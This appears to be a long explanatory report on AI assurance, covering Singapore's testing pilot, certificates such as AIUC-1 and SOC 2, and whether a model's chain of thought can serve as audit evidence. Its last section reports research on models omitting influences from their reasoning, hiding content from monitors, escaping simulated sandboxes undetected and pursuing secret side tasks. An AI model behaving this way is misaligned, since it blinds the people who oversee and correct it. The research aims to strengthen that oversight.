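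The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which many frontier developers have signed, gives developers a reason to consider internal audit. As Gomez and colleagues describe commitment 8, signatories must make someone responsible for assessing whether their processes for managing systemic risks are adequate, and must report the results to the board or an equivalent body. Systemic risks are, roughly, those that could cause harm on a very large scale. The code lets a company choose whether internal auditors or someone else does the assessment. Because the results go to the board, the commitment mainly serves to inform its members, and the public may learn nothing from it.

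Some frontier developers very likely have internal auditors already. Google, for instance, belongs to a listed company, where internal audit is standard. But those auditors may spend their time on accounts, purchasing and ordinary computer security. In December 2025, Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that assurance at frontier developers extended to company-wide governance or to whether a company followed its own safety framework. Most of the assurance they found consisted of security certificates and outside tests of particular abilities. They also cite an earlier concern raised by Jonas Schuett, an AI governance researcher, that internal auditors may struggle to remain independent in a fast-moving company still run by its founders.

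## Singapore's pilot of outside testing for generative AI applications

In February 2025, Singapore's media and telecoms regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), and its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot to learn how outside specialists test generative AI applications in practice. By May they had paired 17 organisations that had built or deployed such applications with 16 specialist testing firms.

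About half of these organisations were from Singapore and the rest were from eight other places, including Germany, Britain and the United States. According to the AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025), the applications came from ten industries, including banking, healthcare and technology. Sixteen were already in use, seven of them only by a limited group. Twelve served employees and five served customers or the public. The applications included an airport's chatbot, a bank's email writer and a hiring tool. The hiring tool's tester calculated impact ratios like those New York City requires.

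The pilot required an outside firm to test the whole application, not just the language model inside it. In *Evaluating Accuracy and Preventing Misuse in a GenAI Anti-Money Laundering Assistant*, Resaro, one of the testing firms, gives a good reason for testing the whole application: the same model could pass or fail tests for invented content depending on the instructions and context an application gave it. The pilot didn't cover company processes, such as who approved changes to an application.

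Deployers each chose which risks to test and worried most about inaccurate answers. Most testers ran only a few hundred test cases, and many pairings took 50 to 100 hours of work. Thirteen of the 17 had trouble finding or creating suitable test data.

At least some testers seem to have worked for free. The AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025), which includes the rules for the successor programme, mentions testers who earlier worked for free and may now want to charge. Even unpaid testers may therefore have hoped for a later contract.

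### Colonoscopy reports

Changi General Hospital, a large public hospital in Singapore, built an application that summarises a patient's colonoscopy report and the laboratory's report on any tissue removed. It also recommends when the patient should have another examination, following guidelines from an American task force. The hospital wanted to use the application widely without having staff check every summary. It had been scoring the summaries with a standard software tool but wasn't sure it could rely on the scores.

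The AI Verify Foundation's *Medical Report Summarisation* (2025) describes how SoftServe, a consulting company, tested the application on about 100 anonymised sets of past reports. Medical experts helped supply the correct recommendation and values for eight facts, such as the number of polyps. The application normally wrote a paragraph, so the hospital changed the application's instructions to make it also list the eight facts in a fixed format, which let SoftServe compare each fact with the experts' answer. SoftServe also turned the guidelines into a short program that worked out which recommendation should follow from the facts. The work took the two teams about 30 hours.

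The accuracy figures are confidential, but SoftServe and the hospital reported that the application sometimes gave the right recommendation after getting a fact wrong. This can happen because different facts may lead to the same recommendation. Under the 2020 version of the guidelines, a patient with five to ten adenomas (polyps that can become cancerous) should generally return after three years, as should a patient with a single adenoma of 10 mm or more. If the application misreads a 12 mm adenoma as 8 mm in a patient with six adenomas, the recommendation is still correct. If the patient has only one adenoma, the same mistake may lead the application to recommend returning in seven to ten years instead of three. A tester who checked only final recommendations would pass the first case and could miss the error if the sample included no case like the second.

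The case study reports only one change to the application, the new output format. It also suggests showing the sentence behind each fact, so that a doctor can check it quickly, and sending uncertain cases to a person. The teams thought 100 sets of reports were too few to cover the variety of real ones, and mentioned 1,000 as the number needed to predict accuracy in use.

### Investment research

Unique, a software company, sells banks an assistant that helps their staff search for stocks and draft recommendations to clients. Like the airline's chatbot, the assistant retrieves passages from documents and gives them to a language model. The AI Verify Foundation's *Investment Research Assistant* (2025) describes how QuantPi, a German testing firm, tested the search and the written answers separately. QuantPi used about 100 anonymised samples from Unique and another 100 that it had altered, for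 example by adding typing errors.

To test the search, QuantPi checked whether the right passage was among the ten retrieved and how high it ranked. One of its measures was mean reciprocal rank, which is the average of the scores for all the questions. A question scores 1 if the first relevant passage is ranked first, 1/2 if it is second, 1/4 if it is fourth, and so on. If the first relevant passage ranked first for one question and fourth for another, the average would be (1 + 0.25)/2, or 0.625.

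QuantPi measured how close each answer was in meaning to a reference answer, and what share of its claims also appeared in the retrieved passages. Testers often call the second measure "faithfulness", but "grounding" is a clearer name because the measure doesn't show what caused the answer. The search needs its own test because a fully grounded answer can still be wrong. The airline's chatbot, for example, would have scored well on grounding because it summarised its 2021 article accurately.

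The definition of grounding can change the result. Suppose the assistant says that a fund charges 1.2 per cent a year, and the passages don't mention fees. The claim fails if grounding means that the passages support it, but passes if grounding only means that they don't contradict it. The AI Verify Foundation warns that metrics with the same name may use either definition.

Unique and QuantPi didn't publish the scores. They said the sample was too small for much statistical confidence and that they couldn't tell whether a score of 0.4 was good or bad without a similar application to compare with. On a page titled *AI Verify Foundation*, Unique says the tests showed where poor search results led to poor answers, and that it adjusted its search methods and its instructions to the model. Unique gives no before-and-after figures, so a bank can't tell how much the changes helped.

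The test took 76 hours of staff time and $3.60 in charges for the language model. Unique didn't give QuantPi access to every internal part of its assistant, partly because time was short and partly to protect its intellectual property.

### Testing the steps in between

The pilot's most useful lesson is that testers should check an application's intermediate steps as well as its final output. Suppose an application has four steps, each right 95 per cent of the time, and a mistake in any step makes the final answer wrong. If the mistakes are independent, the final answer will be right 0.95^4, or about 81 per cent, of the time. An application with three perfect steps and one that is right 81 per cent of the time would get the same overall score. Testing each step shows the application's owner whether to fix one step or improve all four.

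IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), a voluntary guide that grew out of the pilot, describes two ways to find the faulty part of an application. Testers can run one part alone, for instance to check whether the search retrieves the right document. They can also remove a part and see how the application's results change, as the airline's auditors did with the old article. The guide recommends testing the parts even when the answers look right. A chatbot may retrieve an irrelevant document and still answer correctly, perhaps because the model learned the fact in training. If the fact later changes, the chatbot could give wrong answers even after someone updates the documents.

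Intermediate steps also make an application easier to explain, although the model itself remains just as opaque. A doctor who sees "six adenomas, largest 12 mm" next to a recommendation can check both numbers against the report and look up the guideline, even though she still doesn't know how the model found the numbers in the text.

At Changi, the same language model listed the facts and made the recommendation, and it could have reached that recommendation without relying on those facts. SoftServe's program could detect a recommendation that didn't follow from the listed facts, but agreement between the two doesn't prove that the model used them. The hospital could avoid this uncertainty by using the model only to extract the facts and having the program make the recommendation. A lender could do the same with loan applications.

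Testers need records of what each part of the application received and produced, but they don't need the model's weights. The deployer can often provide these records without asking the model's developer, as long as it has kept them. In four of the 17 cases, testers lacked detailed enough records. After testing an assistant for money-laundering investigators, Resaro and its client concluded in *FinMate* (2025) that companies should build in thorough logging from the start. According to *Investment Insights For Relationship Managers* (2025), a wealth manager whose assistant summarises internal research added information about each document and its validity so that staff could trace and check the answers.

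### What a clean test proves

An application can pass a few hundred tests without a failure and still fail many times in wide use. When no test fails, dividing three by the number of tests gives a 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate. For 300 test conversations, that bound is about 1 per cent, or 10,000 failures in a million conversations.

| Tests without a failure | Upper bound on failure rate | Failures still possible in a million conversations |
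|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6% | 60,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

A single failure in 300 conversations would raise the bound to about 1.6 per cent. IMDA suggests at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one. Samples of that size are large enough to find common faults but far too small to rule out rare ones.

The guide also repeats a mistake from the pilot report, where a guest article claimed that about 10,000 prompts would detect a failure rate of 0.01 per cent with 99.99 per cent confidence. At that rate, the chance of seeing at least one failure in 10,000 prompts is only about 63 per cent (1 − 0.9999^10,000). Reaching 99.99 per cent would take about 92,000 prompts.

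These bounds assume that the tests are independent and resemble real use. If a tester makes a misspelt copy of each of 100 questions, the resulting 200 tests provide less information than 200 different questions would, because an application that fails on the original will probably fail on the copy too.

### Correcting for an AI grader's mistakes

Few companies can pay experts to mark thousands of answers, so testers often use another language model instead. Most of the pilot's testers did this for at least part of the marking. An AI grader can be inconsistent or favour longer answers, and one that marks an agent's work from a transcript can be misled by the transcript's contents. PwC, which tested two applications in the pilot, warned that a grader might also be biased if it uses the same model as the application, although PwC hadn't seen this happen.

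A tester can correct the overall failure rate if people have marked enough of the same answers to show how often the grader is wrong. Suppose the grader catches 90 per cent of failures and clears 95 per cent of good answers, and it reports a failure rate of 8 per cent. If the true rate is p, the grader flags 0.90p of all answers correctly and 0.05(1 − p) by mistake:

0.90p + 0.05(1 − p) = 0.08

This gives p = 0.03/0.85, or about 3.5 per cent. In 1,000 answers there would be about 35 failures, and the grader would catch 32 of them. It would also flag 48 of the 965 good answers, so most of its 80 flags would be false alarms.

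The correction depends heavily on how well the tester knows the grader's error rates. If the grader cleared 97 per cent of good answers instead of 95, the true failure rate would be 5.7 per cent. If it cleared 92 per cent, the true rate would be zero, because false alarms would account for all the flags. A tester who estimated the 95 per cent from only 100 good answers couldn't confidently rule out 92 or 97. So the AI grader saves work on the thousands of test answers, but experts may still have to mark several hundred.

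### What followed the pilot

IMDA published version 1.0 of the testing guide in January 2026, after a consultation that drew comments from more than 60 companies. The guide covers inaccuracy, biased decisions, undesirable content, leaks of sensitive data and attacks through prompts. Under the guide, companies choose their own pass mark, but they should set it before they test so that they don't adjust it to fit the results. Litmus, a government testing service, uses a default pass mark of 95 per cent safe responses and investigates even a single failure if the consequences could be serious.

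The pilot's successor, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, opened in July 2025. It still matches deployers with testers and may pay part of the fee. By May 2026, Singapore's scheme had supported tests of 30 applications, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange, ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026). That total probably includes the pilot's 17, since the newest group had 13. Changi General Hospital returned with a different application, a chatbot that answers junior doctors' questions about diagnosis and drug doses.

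In May 2026 Singapore also announced a programme to accredit testing firms, the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme*. It could help a deployer choose a competent tester, but it accredits the firms, not the applications they test. Enterprise Singapore reported that Singapore has proposed an international standard for benchmarks and adversarial tests of generative AI. The standard should make different testers' results easier to compare.

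In October, IMDA released a guide to testing AI agents. Chee (2026) reported in *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety* that the guide's checks cover the tools an agent uses, the data it accesses and the decisions it makes. Checking intermediate steps matters even more for agents because they can do harm on the way to a correct result. For example, an agent might open ten other customers' files before issuing the right refund.

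### What outsiders still can't learn

Companies volunteered for the pilot, so their applications may have been safer than most. People checked the output in 12 of the 17 cases, so the pilot is a weaker guide to applications that run without human review. Some tests were narrower than the pilot's rules suggest. For example, the wealth manager withheld its own prompts and documents to protect data, so its tester used other data and focused on the underlying model.

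The results also become outdated quickly. The wealth manager's engineers constantly improved parts of the assistant and sometimes switched to a newer model. Unique and QuantPi postponed examining how the results would change if Unique replaced the language model.

The public can't see even the pilot's old results, and the AI Verify Foundation and IMDA chose not to see them either. The Sandbox's results also stay with the deployer and the tester unless they agree to share them. Keeping results private probably made it easier to recruit companies and persuade them to discuss their difficulties. But the pilot gave the public no overall opinion on any application, so despite its name it did not give outsiders assurance in the accounting sense. Singapore's case studies explain the tests in detail but omit the scores. For example, the Changi case study describes how SoftServe checked the application's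 polyp counts but not how often they were wrong. New York's audits, by contrast, give applicants figures without explanations.

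## Certificates and audit reports shown to customers

Most companies in Singapore's pilot kept their test results private, but companies like these may still want customers to know that someone independent has looked at their AI. Software vendors usually show this with a certificate or an accountant's report. AI vendors now advertise ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, SOC 2 reports and, since 2025, AIUC-1 certificates. A vendor can hold all three without anyone having asked why its system gave a particular answer.

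### What the assessors examine

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for management systems, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines an organisation uses to run its AI. Suppose the insurer that flagged the storm damage claim had bought its assistant from a software vendor. A certification body would check that the vendor has an AI policy, assesses its products' risks and effects on people, audits itself and corrects the problems it finds. The vendor chooses which parts of its business the certificate covers, and records why it applies or leaves out each of the standard's 38 listed controls.

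The standard sets no maximum error rate. A vendor could consider the risk of flagging honest claims, accept it, write down its reasons and still get the certificate.

In a SOC 2 report, an accounting firm assesses the controls that a service company uses to protect data and keep its service running. The AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, writes the criteria, which cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Only security is compulsory. In a Type 1 report, the auditor gives an opinion on the design of the controls on one date. In a Type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether the controls worked over a past period, often six or twelve months, and lists the tests and any failures. A vendor that rents its language model from a developer can leave the developer's controls out of the report if the report discloses the omission.

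Even a clean SOC 2 report reveals little about whether the assistant flags the right claims. Sensiba's *AI Accuracy* says these reports weren't designed to validate an AI system's accuracy or check it for bias, although Sensiba, an accounting firm, sells another kind of report for that purpose. The AICPA is revising SOC 2. *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026) reported a consultation on the criteria in October, and CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria* (2026) covered another in November, on how companies describe their systems.

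AIUC-1 is the only one of these that requires tests of the AI's behaviour. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that also sells insurance, created it for AI agents. An outside auditor reviews the vendor's controls. Sensiba, which is provisionally accredited to do this work, says the review includes production code, configuration and logs. AIUC then attacks the agent with thousands of hostile prompts and decides whether to issue the certificate.

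AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, sent to the Financial Stability Board (an international body of financial regulators) in July 2026, gives the example of an agent that might pay an unauthorised refund. The auditor would look for a list of approved tools, a limit on transactions and a record of each tool the agent used. The tester would try to make the agent exceed its authority. The bank using the agent would still have to decide whether the remaining risk was acceptable.

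| | ISO/IEC 42001 | SOC 2 | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | How a company manages its AI | Controls over a service, mainly security | Controls on one agent, and its behaviour in tests |
| Result | Certificate | Accountant's opinion | Certificate |
| Period | Usually three years, with yearly checks | One date, or a past period | One year, with tests at least every quarter |
| Explanation of behaviour | An objective the company may adopt | Not required | Logs and cited sources, but not causes |

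For the storm claim, AIUC-1's logs would probably show which documents the assistant opened before it flagged the claim, but they wouldn't show why those documents led to a flag. AIUC treats documents describing the model as optional. It advises banks to regard a model's account of its own reasoning as unverified, and would prefer them to keep records of inputs, retrieved files, actions and human approvals. That advice is sensible, but similar records couldn't explain every wrong answer from the fictional airline's chatbot.

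### The accountants' joint offering

In October 2026, the AICPA and AIUC announced a joint assurance certification, which they describe as the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). It combines a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1 certification and quarterly retesting. The AICPA's Journal of Accountancy describes it as a pilot, with a full launch expected in early 2027.

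The combination fills a gap, since a SOC 2 auditor doesn't normally test what an agent does when a customer tries to trick it. Quarterly retests are also better than yearly ones. But if a vendor changes its agent at a random time, the next quarterly test is on average about six weeks away, and Brundage and colleagues warned that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days. AIUC recommends that banks reassess an agent after any material change, such as a new model version or a new tool. If vendors also had to reassess their agents after such changes, buyers would have less reason to worry about the weeks between tests.

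The retests also have to take place. In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that TRUSTe, which sold privacy seals to websites, had skipped more than 1,000 of the yearly checks it promised. Lenny Zeltser, a security executive, suggests in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that buyers ask for evidence from the latest quarterly test, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

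### One public announcement

KPMG (2026) announced in August that it was the first of the Big Four accounting firms to earn AIUC-1 certification. The certification covers one product, aIQ Capture, which KPMG calls an "agentic AI organizational intelligence platform". The product went through more than 900 tests, including tests for invented content, unsafe content and prompt injection (hidden instructions meant to hijack an agent).

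KPMG's announcement doesn't include how many tests the product passed or what counted as a pass. It also leaves out the version tested, the tools and data covered, any exclusions, the dates, the auditor's name and who may read the full report. A reader can't tell whether KPMG changed anything as a result of the tests. Some omissions are normal in a press release, but this announcement is what most people will see.

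Even a perfect score wouldn't rule out rare failures, and a real attacker would try kinds of attack the test didn't include. The announcement quotes a KPMG executive on the need to show that agents "behave as intended under real-world conditions", which is much more than a certificate for one product can establish.

A business customer could ask KPMG for more information. Vendors usually share full SOC 2 reports only with customers and serious prospects, often under a confidentiality agreement. They can publish a shorter version, called SOC 3, but it leaves out the detailed tests and results. Someone whose insurance claim the assistant flagged would normally not be able to see the full report.

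### Due diligence and reasonable care

In law, due diligence is roughly the care a reasonable person takes to find out the relevant facts before acting. If a claimant sued the insurer over its assistant, the insurer could show that it had read the vendor's reports, asked about any failures and limited what the assistant could do. That would be better evidence of care than a sales presentation, but a court would also want to know whether the reports covered the part that failed. In the Air Canada case, for example, a supplier's certificate might not have covered the airline's own fare information.

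A 2004 ruling about company accounts shows how far a defendant can rely on an auditor. American securities law gives banks that sell a company's bonds a due diligence defence if the offering documents turn out to be false. They can generally rely on audited accounts unless they had reason to doubt them. WorldCom, a telecoms company that collapsed in 2002 after an accounting fraud, had clean audit opinions, but it reported much lower network costs relative to revenue than its competitors. A federal judge held that a jury could find this should have made the banks that sold its bonds investigate. She also refused to let them rely in the same way on accountants' letters about unaudited figures. Such letters resemble limited assurance.

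Most buyers of AI have no such statutory defence, but a court judging their care would probably ask similar questions. If the insurer's staff had complained about the assistant for months, a valid certificate might not help the insurer much. A report that listed a failure could even hurt an insurer that had received it and done nothing. AIUC itself told the Financial Stability Board that assurance doesn't transfer accountability away from the institution using the AI.

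### Misleading claims about AI

In the United States, a vendor needs a reasonable basis for an objective claim before advertising it, and the FTC can act against companies that don't have one. In 2025 it took action against Workado, which advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98 per cent accurate. According to the FTC, independent testing found that the tool was right only 53 per cent of the time on general-purpose text. The FTC's explanation was that the model had been trained or fine-tuned to classify academic text, although Workado had presented the tool as suitable for a wide range of writing. The final order, in August 2025, bars Workado from making claims about the effectiveness of such products without competent and reliable evidence.

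An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate wouldn't have supplied evidence for Workado's advertised accuracy rate, because the assessor doesn't confirm such rates. Nor would a SOC 2 report on the company's security. Similarly, a certificate for a vendor's management system doesn't support the claim that "our AI is certified safe".

Under the FTC's guides on environmental advertising, a company that displays a certificate still needs evidence for every claim that customers would reasonably take from it. The guides don't cover AI, but the same reasoning applies. If customers take a badge to mean that an assistant gives accurate answers, the vendor should have evidence of accuracy or explain what the badge covers.

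### Whether labels change trust

People often say they value certificates. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), an interview study of AI labels, found that labels from an unbiased third party were the most popular option. It is less clear whether people act on certificates.

*Formal verification for robo-advisors* (Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues, 2025) asked 520 people in Germany to imagine that they had inherited €100,000 and could let an online bank's adviser invest some of it. Participants got an AI adviser with no information about its quality, an AI adviser certified by TÜV (a German inspection body known for checking cars), an AI adviser with a mathematical proof that it worked correctly, or a certified human adviser.

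| Adviser | Trust (1 to 5) | Feeling of understanding the adviser (1 to 5) | Average investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, no information | 3.16 | 2.95 | €51,673 |
| AI, certified | 3.06 | 3.16 | €54,454 |
| AI, mathematically proven | 3.04 | 3.30 | €56,020 |
| Certified human | 3.27 | 3.25 | €59,696 |

Neither trust nor investment differed significantly among the AI advisers. The certificate could still have had a modest effect, because investments varied widely from person to person. A rough 95 per cent range for its effect on investment is from €5,000 less to €10,000 more. Participants also read that the certificate did not ensure that the adviser functioned correctly, and few vendors would include that caveat with their own certificates.

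Participants did feel they understood the proven adviser better than the one they had no information about. But a proof that software does what it should doesn't explain how it works, so some of that feeling was probably unjustified.

Trust depended much more on whether people then heard that their investment had gained 10 per cent a year or lost 3 per cent. Returns are a crude way to judge an adviser, since a good one can lose money in a bad market.

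A seal can also lead people to expect things it doesn't cover. Tausch and colleagues cite Houston and Taylor's 1999 study of WebTrust, a seal for online shops that the AICPA helped create. The seal covered the shops' business and security practices, but it led shoppers to expect better products.

Warnings seem to have similarly small effects. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,610 people and an AI system that flattered its users. A label disclosing the flattery lowered moral trust in the system by 0.18 standard deviations, so about 57 per cent of people who saw no label had more moral trust in the system than the average person who saw one. Trust in its performance fell by 0.11 standard deviations, and a plain notice that the system was an AI had no detectable effect. The labels did little to reduce the influence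 of the AI's advice.

The warning was true, so trust at least moved in the right direction. But neither experiment compared good and bad AI systems under the same label, so we don't know whether labels help people tell the systems apart.

### The case for certificates, and who sells them

A certificate can be useful even if consumers ignore it. If large customers refuse to buy from uncertified vendors, those vendors have to keep logs, put someone in charge and, for AIUC-1, let outsiders attack their product. This gives buyers a minimum standard. It also gives an assessor access that customers rarely have. Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier CPAs as AI system evaluators* notes that AI developers seldom let anyone check their software.

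One assessment can serve thousands of customers, none of whom could afford to audit the vendor alone. *AIUC-1 Certification*, a page from Fin, which holds the certificate, gives an estimate of about 4 to 10 weeks for the process. Because auditors assess every vendor against the same standard, buyers can in principle compare vendors.

In practice, the vendor chooses both the auditor and the scope. Zeltser notes that AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so two vendors could certify very different parts of similar products. Vendors can meet some of its controls on safety and effects on society with documents alone. He adds that accounting firms compete for repeat business and that promises of "fast and easy" reports have threatened SOC 2's credibility. Journal of Accountancy reports that the AICPA has issued guidance to help accountants identify quality risks when they review other firms' SOC 2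 work.

In *Schellman CEO*, an opinion piece calling for minimum qualifications for assessors, Desai (2026) warns that when major risks fall outside an assessment, customers may mistake limited findings for a broader endorsement. The White House's accord with AI developers sets no such qualifications. Avani Desai runs Schellman, the first firm accredited to audit against AIUC-1. Six months earlier, Fieldguide (2026), which sells AI agents to auditors and holds all three credentials, had announced its AIUC-1 certificate with a quotation from Desai praising "some of the most rigorous technical testing we've seen". A customer could easily take that as an endorsement of the product.

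Many of those who argue that AI needs assurance also sell it. Accounting Today's *Accountants well positioned to meet growing demand for AI assurance* describes a report in which the AICPA and its Canadian counterpart present black-box models as an opportunity for their members. Scottish Financial News' *Demand for AI trust fuels new audit frontier* reports that Deloitte, EY and PwC are developing AI assurance services and that some insurers have begun to cover AI. These organisations may be right about the need for assurance, but they would gain if buyers came to see a certificate as essential.

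AIUC's position is the most awkward because it writes the standard, accredits the auditors, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells insurance that vendors can qualify for with the certificate. Zeltser compares this with the credit rating agencies, which were paid by the companies they rated and gave overly generous ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that careless certification would cost them money, because they would have to pay for losses caused by agents they had certified and insured.

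This is a real incentive that ordinary auditors rarely have, but it applies only to certified agents that AIUC also insures, and only to losses the policy covers. If an assistant wrongly flags an honest claim and the claimant gives up, nobody files a claim on AIUC's policy, so AIUC loses nothing.

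## Whether a model's account of its own reasoning can serve as evidence

AIUC advises banks to treat a model's account of its own reasoning as unverified, which leaves open whether an auditor can verify it. The account may be an explanation the model gives if someone asks after it has answered, or the chain of thought that many models write out before they answer.

An explanation that a model writes after answering can't have influenced the answer. The model produces it by reading the conversation so far and continuing it, much as a different model could. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic's researchers traced how one of the company's smaller models added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked how it had got 95, the model described the standard school method of carrying the one.

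Models might still have some access to their own internal states. Researchers test for this by inserting a concept into a model's internal activity and asking the model whether it detects anything. Shiller (2026), in *LLM Introspection*, repeated such experiments on many models and found the results "fairly messy", because much of the apparent introspection could have other causes. So an auditor should probably treat an explanation that a model gives on request as a suggestion about what to test.

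A chain of thought is more promising as evidence, because the model processes its own text as it generates more. That text can affect the answer, but it may not.

### The hint test

The standard test of faithfulness is to introduce something that may influence a model's answer and check whether the model reports it. A researcher asks a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a hint, such as a note that a professor thinks the answer is C. If the model chose A the first time and C the second, the hint probably changed its answer. The researcher keeps only those cases and counts how many of the model's written accounts mention the hint. If the hint changed 200 answers and 50 accounts mention it, the rate is 25 per cent.

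Some of the 200 answers may have changed by chance. If 40 would have moved to the hinted option without any hint, the hint changed only 160. If all 50 mentions are among those 160, the rate is 31 per cent.

Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) used six kinds of hint and made a similar correction. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 per cent of the time and R1, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, 39 per cent. Both mentioned it less often on harder questions. The accounts that left out the hint were longer on average than those that included it, so the models weren't omitting it to be brief. Newer models have long since replaced both, and these rates are mainly of historical interest.

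An auditor could run this test on the insurer's assistant by adding a line to honest claims saying that a manager already doubts the customer. The result might not carry over to other kinds of hint. It also wouldn't mean that three-quarters of the assistant's stated reasons were false, because an account can leave out one cause and be right about the rest.

If the assistant mentions such an influence 25 per cent of the time, its reasoning is more useful to an auditor than to the woman with the storm claim. If her neighbourhood influenced the flag, the explanation of her claim probably won't mention it. But an auditor who reads the reasoning for 11 affected claims has about a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one mention (1 − 0.75^11), provided the omissions are independent. If the assistant mentioned the neighbourhood only 1 per cent of the time, the auditor would need about 300 affected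 claims for a similar chance.

### Models are writing down less

In March 2026, OpenAI reported that models were surprisingly bad at controlling what appeared in their reasoning. It considered this good news for anyone trying to monitor them.

That view has become harder to defend. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September and assessed that it could control its reasoning text better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to include incriminating information in it, though OpenAI saw no evidence that Astra hid messages in the text. According to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026), OpenAI explained that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models did, which the company said it hadn't intended. The Stack reported that Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models before release, independently reviewed Astra and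 confirmed that its reasoning was harder to monitor.

On 2 December UK AISI published results from its tests of several models in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) and an accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026). Monitors are usually other AI models that read an agent's actions, its reasoning or both and try to stop it before it does harm. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found that many of the properties monitors depend on were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

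The institute measured how hard a mathematics problem each model could solve without writing any working. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. No model tested earlier had solved problems that would take such a student more than about 6 minutes.

In a test, the institute also told models to leave particular content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than older ones but still struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. The institute has no figures on how often models do this in ordinary use.

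In the third experiment, models tried to escape a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what an agent can reach. The monitor saw only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45 per cent of the attempts by Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. Mythos refused to try in 64 per cent of runs, so about 16 per cent of all its runs ended in an undetected escape. The institute used a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps. Still, an auditor who stops using reasoning text would have to rely mostly on records of actions, and this result suggests that those are becoming less reliable too.

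OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Wang and colleagues, measured how much a model can do without written reasoning and how well it can control the reasoning it does write. Models with lower perplexity, which means they predict text better, could do more without written reasoning. A model that gives each correct next word a probability of 1 in 8, for example, has a perplexity of 8. Some changes to a model's architecture also improved this ability. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results, could increase a model's control over its written reasoning, as could training on text from other models.

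OpenAI acknowledges that neither measure directly captures how easy a model is to monitor, but it expects monitoring through written reasoning to get harder as models become more intelligent. The first finding is the more worrying because every developer tries to lower perplexity. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence that points the same way, and its author asks all frontier developers to publish how the two are related in their own models, as OpenAI has.

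Developers may be able to avoid this trend if they choose to train against it. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes training that encourages a model's reasoning to retain as much information as possible about its final output. The training substantially restored monitorability in models that the researchers had deliberately made harder to monitor, and it improved monitors' predictions for ordinary models on three benchmarks.

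### When the text has to contain the working

People who defend reasoning text as evidence mostly accept that it is incomplete. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by researchers from several developers, institutes and non-profits, called it imperfect and possibly fragile but still worth using alongside other methods.

One argument for treating a model's written reasoning as evidence is based on how language models work. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, usually using a fixed number of layers of computation for each. If a task takes more consecutive steps than the layers allow, the model has to write down an intermediate result and read it back. For example, an assistant that reconciles 300 payments to find a missing one will probably need to record running totals. An auditor can then check the part of the actual calculation that appears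 in the text.

Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, add that most practical uses don't require full faithfulness. Someone who wants to know whether a coding agent cheated on its tests needs only enough text to reveal the cheating. The paper scores a monitor by multiplying the share of bad cases it catches by the share of good cases it clears. A monitor that catches 80 per cent and clears 90 per cent scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores zero. Monitors given the reasoning did better than those given only the actions, and longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor.

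In *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, tested whether monitors could catch agents attempting a secret side task. Access to GPT-5's reasoning, which OpenAI provided, raised the catch rate by more than 50 percentage points. The gain was much smaller for Claude Sonnet 4.5, perhaps because METR had only summaries of its reasoning, or because monitors already caught it very often without the summaries. Outside investigators have also used reasoning records in an inquiry after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI library Hugging Face.

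All these results are for models older than Astra, and the argument from difficulty covers fewer tasks as models learn to do more without written reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tested Astra on a wider range of problems than mathematics. It estimated that, without written reasoning, Astra correctly completes about half of the tasks that take a person 15 to 40 minutes. The same researchers, using data up to April 2026, had expected models to pass 7 minutes by 2028.

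When an agent works for days on a software project, the text it writes is still likely to contain much of its reasoning. But a claims handler at the insurer might need ten minutes for a storm claim, so a model like Astra may be able to decide it without writing anything, and any reasoning it does write could be incidental to the decision. Most decisions that consumers care about, such as a refund or a place on a shortlist, would take a person roughly as long.

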